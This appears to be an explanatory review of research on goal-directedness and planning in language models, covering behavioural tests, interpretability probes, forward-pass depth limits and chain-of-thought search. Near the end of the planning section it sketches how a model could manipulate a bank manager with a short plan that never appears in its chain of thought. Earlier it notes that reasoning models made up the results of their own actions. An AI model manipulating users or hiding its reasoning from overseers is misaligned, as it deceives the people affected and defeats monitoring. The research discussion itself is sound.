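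To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. They asked the model to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of that size but otherwise chose perfectly. In a second task, they gave the model the heights and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of these.

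Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the data can't rule it out. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error and averaging sixteen quarters it, so measuring less made the models' estimates less accurate. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, and then built the wrong towers without doing so.

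Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. The score was not strongly related to ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, yet did no better than other models when they also had to choose which towers to build.

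This counts somewhat against a tight link between competence and wanting, but the tasks involved at most five blocks, and Soares was writing about projects that nobody can finish without persistence. The models are also old now. Everitt and colleagues tried models that think before they answer, but left them out of the study because these models often made up the results of their own actions.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case it could be pursuing that aim effectively when it stops measuring early. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model has little drive or is driven towards something else.

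### Looking inside an agent on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's activations as well as its behaviour while it found its way to a goal. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It was given a text map of a grid with walls, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and chose one step at a time. The researchers showed it the whole map because models did badly when part of it was hidden, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of purpose.

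The model chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to accidents of layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it can take an instrumental step. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, this is a very mild case of what Soares predicted, a target that comes from training and persists when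 the prompt gives no reason to pursue it. But the key was more of a distraction than a goal, since the model usually ignored it when it was out of the way.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls. A linear probe did much worse, identifying 39.1% of squares correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the network.

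On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from the model's imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of those steps must have been right on the map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the real grid explained the model's steps better than the reconstructed map did, perhaps because the researchers had to reduce each imprecise position to a single square.

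Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. The table gives the next-step accuracy of the best of these probes and the accuracy of the separate map probe's reconstruction.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the map | 75% | 60% | not given |

Before the model reasoned, the best step-predicting probe got all of the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a model walking down a corridor takes the same step several times. After the model reasoned, predictions were better for the first four steps and worse beyond that. Reasoning apparently shifts the model's activations away from the layout and the longer route and towards the next step.

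All this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where researchers changed the plan inside the network and it pushed the boxes a different way. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer at the positions their probes had read, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the map text or just before the answer. The probes may therefore be reading information that the model doesn't use at that point.

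### Whether goals can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard think no such measurement can be objective. They argue mainly that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. You can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the behaviour you've seen will often fit both versions. A score then measures how well the system fits the description someone chose, so it depends partly on that choice.

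The scores can also depend on how the researcher sets up the problem. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random does as well as one looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives 0 whenever a system can't affect the goal, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case. With two competing mice, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

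They think looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then tried to train linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the goals are.

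Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept the reply that a measure can be useful without being objective, as long as people state its assumptions and don't apply it too widely. A stronger reply, to the experiment with the small networks, is that its classifiers failed to read the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas researchers usually study the activations of one network at a time. In the Sokoban player, doing so was enough to find the plan and change it.

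The vagueness of goals is also less of an obstacle when researchers can change the situation. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow, they can put a yellow sponge in the maze. They can't separate two goals that would have led to the same action in every situation so far, which is the difficulty Soares raised with birth control. Before its invention, nobody could have told from people's behavior whether they wanted descendants or just the things that usually led to them. The equivalent test for a system that answers questions is to vary how the reader will react to the answer, as in the example of the bank's manager. Neither the block-tower study nor the grid study did this, since both named a goal in the prompt and measured how well the model pursued it.

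## From 2023: planning inside language models before the words appear

A language model's activations contain information about tokens beyond the next one, even though the model learns to predict one token at a time, which doesn't obviously require working out later ones. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, would write beyond the next token from its activations at a single token. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own later output more than 48% of the time.

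If a probe can predict a model's later tokens, that doesn't show that the model planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the model has nothing to plan.

### Preparation or breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network's computation at one token can help with later ones. In pre-caching, the network computes something specifically to help with a later token, even though it is useless for the current one. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what the current token needs, and some of that also helps later. For instance, recognising that a text is a recipe helps with both the next word and the fiftieth.

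Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later forward passes read the activations of earlier ones. When the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, training also adjusts what the network computes at the first forty-nine tokens. Wu and colleagues removed this effect with what they call myopic training, which adjusts each pass only for its own prediction. The performance a model loses under myopic training measures how much pre-caching helped.

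They first tried it on an artificial task. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current number x, but at one position in a hundred it has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better to compute each one when the number arrives, before it is needed. An ordinary network learned to do this and had an error of 0.096, while a myopic one had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

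English text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured their loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability, on a geometric average. A model that could use nothing from earlier passes had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept nearly all the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. But in a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew.

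The information about later tokens in *Future Lens* may mostly be breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and happen to help with later ones too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the features that result most from pre-caching, or computing in advance for later tokens, tend to be less useful for predicting tokens up to five places further on. To find a plan, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the text changes too.

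### A carrot and a rabbit

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied planning in a rhyme. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had guessed that the model wrote word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

To check, they broke the activations down into features. A feature is a pattern that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. Researchers find features by training a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few of them. The team then traced the features that had contributed to the word "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words,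 "rabbit" and "habit".

The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers tested the result on the real one. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended its line with "habit" instead. By also inserting "green" features from a different poem, they could make "green" the last word. The same change at any other token did not affect the ending.

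The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like", and suppressing "rabbit" also changed that wording. "Like" is therefore an instrumental step, which the model produced partly because it leads to "rabbit".

The team then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote about the peaceful night. With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense although it no longer rhymes.

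This is the same kind of evidence as the plan-editing experiments on the Sokoban network. The model also held more than one candidate, which is part of what search requires. But nobody showed that it compared the lines each candidate would lead to, and it may just have picked the candidate with the stronger association. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features. The plan they found was for a line of verse, and the experiment gives no reason to think it served any purpose beyond that line.

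### Telling planning from improvisation

A smaller model can complete the same couplet without a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Their test for planning has two parts. First, some feature must encode the later word, meaning that the word ranks near the top when the feature is converted directly into scores for every token. Second, the feature must affect how the model gets to that word. If the researchers subtract the feature at an earlier point and let the model continue, the next token and at least one of the tokens in between must change, and the later word must disappear. A feature counts as improvisation if it encodes the word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears.

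Nainani and colleagues ran this test at each step of Gemma's line and found no feature that passed both parts. They then examined the features behind "habit" by hand. Some responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Together, the two groups produced a word related to compulsion with the right sound when the line needed one.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks, such as sorting a list of pairs by their second element. While writing the comma after the name of the list, the model already had features for the "1" that it would need several tokens later to pick out the second element. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

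Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. It was inconclusive for the other 36, for example because the later token already appeared in the question or because the model produced nonsense once the researchers interfered. The researchers found no rule that predicted on which tasks the model would plan.

The researchers also tested Gemma before instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure it was planning towards both a right token and a wrong one, and it reached the correct formula once they suppressed the wrong one. Next-token training had apparently already produced the planning, and instruction tuning made the model better at choosing a plan.

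The test is strict because removing a plan must change the next token. A model that has planned to use "rabbit" but would start its line with "His" either way fails the test at "His", though it could still pass at a later word. Gemma didn't pass at a later word, so it more likely improvised its couplet than planned it. However, the test can only detect plans that the available features capture.

### Writing "an" before "accountant"

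Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The best next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it.

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest usually got "an" right, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting those features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Multiplying the same features by five in models that had got the article wrong made "an" much more likely, so the medium-sized models had the beginnings of the mechanism too. They could work out the later word and still get the article wrong, just as models in a similar task could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

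Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it causes both the later word and earlier words that make room for it. The article task met both conditions, but rhyming couplets mostly met only the first. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It did little planning at the start of the second line, and took the rhyme sound from the end of the first line when the second was nearly finished. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models, but the new words in the middle of the second line fit the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. In a few couplets, the model did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

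### How many steps fit in one forward pass

The rhyme and the article each need only a short calculation. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long a calculation a model can do without writing anything down. They gave the model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. They also gave it the node at the end of one branch, and it had to immediately name the first node on that branch.

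Suppose the branches from node 5 are 12–7–3, 9–1–14 and 2–8–6, and the target is 14. The answer is 9. All three branches look alike from the centre, so a solver can't identify the answer from 12, 9 or 2 alone. It can work backward from 14 to 1 and then to 9. Longer branches require more steps in sequence before it can produce its single-token answer.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the right answer. They counted a model as reaching a given depth if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so the figures below are on the high side.

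| Model | Preparation for the puzzle | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained on it from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Extra training on it | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

Models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on shorter puzzles could solve some with eight. The models could carry out the longer calculation, but training on long puzzles alone didn't teach them to do it. This is probably because a network that has learned four of six steps still can't pick the right branch, so training doesn't reward its progress.

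Earlier work that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite supports this explanation. Small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. When the researchers trained models to write out the backward steps, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

The ceiling is therefore not a fixed limit of the transformer design. It may also be weaker evidence about search than the word "planning" suggests, because a solver that works backward along a branch never has to compare alternatives. The puzzle measures how many dependent steps a model can chain. GPT-5.4's result is still informative, since its ordinary training presumably included many short and long problems, and it reached only seven. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train that model further, so nobody has checked whether it could learn to chain more steps.

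### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model could in principle compute its answer before writing its chain of thought, which would then play no part in reaching that answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of this with a method called Tele-Lens. For each layer of a model, they trained a small network to take the activations at one token of the chain of thought and predict the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

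They applied it to 12 tasks, from commonsense questions to competition mathematics, using up to 4,000 problems per task for training and 500 for testing. Their two models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, hoping it would plan as well as any model of its kind could.

The clearest result comes from the parity task, in which the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models counted through the list in writing. The table gives the probability Tele-Lens assigned to the correct final answer after each of the last digits, where guessing gives 0.5.

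| Model | Two digits still to count | One digit still to count | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Parity is a severe test because the answer can still go either way when only one digit is left to count. But the whole list is in the question, so a model that looked just one digit ahead could have had the answer a step early, and neither model did.

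A probe can miss information present in a form it can't decode. That seems unlikely here, since the models themselves scored close to chance on parity when they had to answer without a chain of thought.

On easier questions, by contrast, from commonsense and general-knowledge tests, Tele-Lens could often guess the answer fairly well within the first few tokens. In almost every task, though, this early guess was less accurate than the model's answer without a chain of thought, which was usually less accurate than its answer after reasoning. The early signal seems to be a heuristic judgement about what sort of answer fits the question. It is still useful. When the guess had very high confidence, Xu, Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B answer at once. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

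The models encoded little information in advance about the reasoning itself. For the model trained on the tasks, the top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. Predictions of the reasoning's total length were mostly poor, though they were good for parity, where that length follows directly from the length of the list.

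### Far ahead in the text, few steps deep

Claude can choose a rhyme a whole line in advance, while Qwen can't predict an answer one digit away. These results are compatible because the two tasks need different amounts of calculation. The word "rabbit" is several words away, but finding it takes only a couple of steps, from the ending of "grab it" to its sound and from the sound to a word. The answer to a parity question comes almost immediately after the last count, but it depends on every count before it. Models can plan far ahead in the text when the calculation is short, but they have trouble with long calculations even when the answer is the next token.

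How far ahead a model plans also depends on the kind of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on strings generated by a formal grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar task, the network's computation before it began to write was related mainly to the first few tokens of its output. In the longer path task, that computation contained a good deal of information about later tokens. The first step of a path depends on where the path has to end, while most grammatical choices depend only on nearby tokens.

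### What small models can show about large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones people use for hard questions. To trace features, researchers need a model's parameters and a second network trained to find the features. Outside researchers have both only for fairly small open models.

Finding a plan in a small model shows that next-token training can produce planning, and larger models trained in a similar way may well plan too. Failing to find one in a small model is much weaker evidence about larger models. Gemma-2-2B improvised a couplet that Claude planned, and although the two models differ in more than size, other comparisons also suggest that size matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares probes for the coming rhyme at the line break with probes at the first word of the next line. If a model works out the rhyme before it starts writing the next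 line, the probe at the line break should do better. In the Gemma-3 family, that probe's accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler technique, which doesn't need a dictionary of features, to change the rhyme in many models. Changing a rhyme early is weaker evidence of planning than Hanna and Ameisen require, because the model may not have chosen the words in between to lead up to the rhyme.

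Training may matter as much as size. During ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" continues from the correct "an", so it never has to deal with its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from what it actually wrote, could put more pressure on it to plan. Today's reasoning models have had a lot of this training, but it also rewards them for planning in writing. Nobody has published a comparable study of the features inside a leading reasoning model.

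Xu, Jettkant and Ruis find their ceiling encouraging for safety, because if models have to write out any long plan, people can read the chain of thought and look for signs of trouble. This would help against an elaborate scheme, but a system can pursue an outcome in the world with a short plan. A system that overstates the risk of a bank run to frighten the manager has to predict that she will reject its advice, think of a figure that would change her mind, and give her that figure. That is about three steps, and if they are no harder than steps on a graph, a model could take them without writing any down.

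## From September 2024: search written out in the chain of thought

A language model can chain only a handful of steps inside one forward pass, but it can chain many more by writing them down. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in September 2024, to do this at length, and other companies soon built similar reasoning models. These models' chains of thought often read like a search, with the model trying an approach, finding a problem, then going back and trying another. Because the search is written in words, researchers can delete parts of it and see whether the answer changes.

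### Why written steps help

The fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another within a forward pass. A longer question gives each layer more to process at once but adds no layers. Each token the model writes adds another pass through all the layers, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 passes in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve as the question grows longer. In the table below, n is the question's length in tokens, and the middle column gives rough figures for n = 1,000.

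| Written steps | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can do |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at best |
| About n | 1,000 | Apply any fixed set of rules that updates a small memory after each token |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Determine whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Solve every problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

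An example of the kind of task in the third row is tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone keeps swapping the cups. The memory only has to hold the ball's position, but the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it.

To prove that written steps give these abilities, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a simple computer and writes one token for each step the computer takes. Such a transformer can run any program, including one that backtracks. The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, and the claim that models can't do the same without writing depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The results show only that suitable weights exist. Training may never produce them, and a million passes through a large model may take more computation than the answer justifies.

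He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested trained models on a puzzle about an object with 60 possible orientations. The model reads a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. The model can't just count how often each rotation occurs, because order matters. For example, tipping a book forwards and then turning it left leaves it in a different position from turning it left first.

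Small transformers that had learned to write down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations with perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Transformers trained to answer directly could follow roughly the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, however long the list was. Their training had included the correct orientation at every position, so lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

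Large models need the chain even sooner. With its chain, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without it, the model never scored above 3%. It did just as badly on two variants of the puzzle that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, so the theoretical limit explains only part of the weakness. A circuit of fixed depth can also solve the parity task in the Tele-Lens study, but the models tested there hadn't learned to, and couldn't give the answer even one digit early.

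### How training on answers favours backtracking

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training in which the model produces 16 outputs for each question, and each output gets a single score relative to the other 15. Training therefore makes every part of a successful output more likely, including a mistake, the sentence identifying it and the second attempt.

A small calculation shows why this favours checking. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right 25% of the time at the first attempt. In half of its outputs it also checks its result. The check catches half of all wrong results and never rejects a right one, and after catching an error the model tries once more with the same chance of success. Those outputs are right with a probability of

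0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.34.

Across all 16 outputs, the average is then about 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.46. An output with a check scores (0.34 − 0.30)/0.46, or about +0.1, on average, while one without a check scores about −0.1. This difference favors checking only weakly, since many unchecked outputs are right and many checked ones are wrong. But the effect accumulates over training, because DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or 5.3 million outputs in all.

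Training reinforces subgoals in the same way. If outputs that first work out an intermediate quantity are more likely to end in a right answer, training makes that step more common. The chain of thought then contains an instrumental step, in plain text, that nobody rewarded directly. But the method can't distinguish habits that cause right answers from those that merely tend to accompany them, so a chain may also contain phrases and detours that don't contribute to the answer.

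At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when it reflected on its work. In the example DeepSeek-AI published, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it stops mid-algebra and starts to re-evaluate the problem step by step. The company had deliberately shown the model no worked examples before this training because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. The company also did not use a second neural network to grade the answers or the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such graders.

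R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. The thoughtful tone of R1's reasoning is therefore partly a style its developers taught it, and a poor guide to how the model reaches its answers.

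### Habits a model needs beforehand

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that already appear in some of a model's outputs. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught the habit of searching directly. They trained small language models from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle like 24 but with a varying target number. One model learned from correct solutions alone, and another from written-out searches that included dead ends. The second model solved about half of the test puzzles, roughly twice as many as the first. After further training that favoured correct answers, it solved over a third of the puzzles it had previously failed.

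In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in ordinary models. They gave a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models, each with 3 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen improved far more. Before the training, it already checked its results and backtracked from time to time, which Llama seldom did. Llama caught up after the researchers showed it examples of checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Examples that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well, as long as they contained these habits.

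This fits the calculation above, in which checking could spread only because half of the outputs already included it. It also suggests that R1-Zero's habits came from its earlier training and that reinforcement learning only selected them.

### Search trees from a board game

A model may list several options and their consequences in its chain of thought, as if planning, but choose its answer in some other way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers chose the game because it is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory.

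Each of 27 models played four games against each of the others, 1,404 games in all. The complete chain of thought was available for 14 of the models, which gave 9,696 chains. GPT-5 converted each chain into a search tree, with the moves the model had considered for itself at the first level, the opponent's replies to each at the second, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the chains by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of these cases and usually differed by a single move in the rest. The two trees had the same depth in 98.6% of the 140.

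Models that wrote out larger trees won more games. The researchers went beyond this correlation by running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at both medium and high reasoning effort. With the same weights, it wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort. So the additional thinking helped, although it may have helped in ways other than search, such as by letting the model read the board more carefully.

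The trees were shallow. The deepest line a model considered averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), which is less than its own move and one reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game, with better players looking further. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people don't write down their thoughts and the earlier researchers had to infer depth from the moves people played.

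Models that considered more candidates for their own next move won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, search depth made no detectable difference. But models that considered more candidates also tended to search deeper, so the two effects are hard to separate in a sample of 14.

### Which moves the models choose

To find out how the models used their trees, the researchers tried to predict each move from the tree that came before it. They scored positions with a heuristic h, which counts things like three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. They then computed the value V of a position s in which the opponent is to move as

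V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (lowest V among the replies in the tree),

using the highest value instead of the lowest wherever the model itself is to move. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later moves count. If γ is 1, only the ends of the lines matter, as in classical game search. If it is 0, the player judges each candidate by how the board looks straight after the move and ignores everything the tree contains beyond that.

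Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply reduces to 1. Looking ahead to the reply changes the player's choice from A to B. With the formula above, B becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 3/7.

For all 13 models with enough data, the best estimate of γ was close to 0. A version that ignored later moves predicted the models' choices better than one that used the whole tree. When only one of the two predicted correctly, it was the version without look-ahead in 1,236 turns and the other in 512. Human players show the opposite pattern. Knowing which candidates a model had considered improved the predictions, particularly for models that considered only a few.

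The heuristic could have caused this result if it suited shallow judgement better than deep judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a generic heuristic, which counted every possible mix of pieces in each line of four squares. The estimate was exactly 0 for 10 of the 13 models. For the others it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort), so a few models may have given later moves some weight.

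The second heuristic doesn't fix another problem. A model often considered the opponent's reply to one candidate but only mentioned another. The whole-tree version then compares the first candidate after the opponent's reply with the second before any reply, which unfairly disadvantages the first. This may explain some of the whole-tree version's poor results.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

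The researchers also edited the chains of three models and had each model choose again from the edited text. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise repeat it. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

| Also deleted | From the discussion of the chosen move | From the longest discussion of another move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
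| All but the paragraphs that consider only the model's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but keeping paragraphs on the opponent's replies too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the announcement changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns, so the first row shows that in at least a third of turns the choice depends on what the model wrote about the move. Chen and colleagues conclude from the other two rows that the deeper look-ahead has almost no effect.

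That conclusion is a little too strong to draw from deletion alone. A model that has examined the replies to a move often ends with a verdict, for instance that the move looks safe. The verdict mentions only the model's own move, so it stays in the text when the analysis of replies is deleted. If the look-ahead influenced the choice of move through that verdict, deleting the look-ahead afterwards would change nothing. The look-ahead still probably contributes little, because the predictions of moves from trees support the same conclusion and don't share this weakness.

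Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out look-ahead and then ignore it. In a long text, it may be unable to use its judgement of where a line of moves ends to evaluate the first move. It may have learned to react to obvious threats, and the models that gave the most weight to their opponent's threats did win more. Its picture of the board several moves ahead may also be unreliable, in which case it is right to ignore it. Finally, thinking takes effort, so human players have a reason to drop lines that won't affect their choice, but a model's training may not discourage it from writing them out.

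These models search but do very little planning by the definitions used for the 24 puzzle, because they hardly judge a move by what it leads to. The result comes from 2025 models playing one unfamiliar game, and it doesn't rule out planning on tasks that models have practiced more in training.

### Plans for a board that isn't there

If a model loses track of the board, its look-ahead would be unreliable, and ignoring it would make sense. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, October 2026) gives examples from tic-tac-toe. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move. The strongest model chose the best move 8% of the time before training and about 76% of the time after.

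In one example it is O's turn, and the board is

O O X
X X ·
· O X

where a dot marks an empty square. The model wrote that O should take the empty square in the middle row, that X would then have to block in the centre, and that O would win. But X already occupies the centre. Nagar and Tan count the move as optimal, which is true but means little, because only two squares are free and X wins on the next turn whichever one O takes. In another example the model described a board with six empty squares as having only one, and still chose an optimal move. In a third it called the board full when four squares were empty.

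These chains show that a model can write a fluent conditional plan about a position that doesn't exist, and that a good move doesn't prove the plan behind it made sense. We can't tell how often this happens from a few selected chains.

Nagar and Tan also used probes on the models' activations to test whether training had taught the models anything about strategy. In the strongest model, a probe for whether a position called for a block or allowed a forced win scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training also didn't teach the model to treat a rotated or mirrored board as the same position. It chose matching moves on only 57% of such pairs. Its activations did become organised much more by how far the game had progressed, which can be worked out from the number of pieces.

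The probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probes could therefore miss a model that works out threats while it writes, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning didn't build strategy into the model's initial representation of a board, but it doesn't show whether the model works out strategy as it writes. The models are also tiny by current standards.

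### The case against calling it search

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan on their own. In their view, a model that writes one token after another can't carry out the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. They proposed that the model suggest plans and separate software check them.

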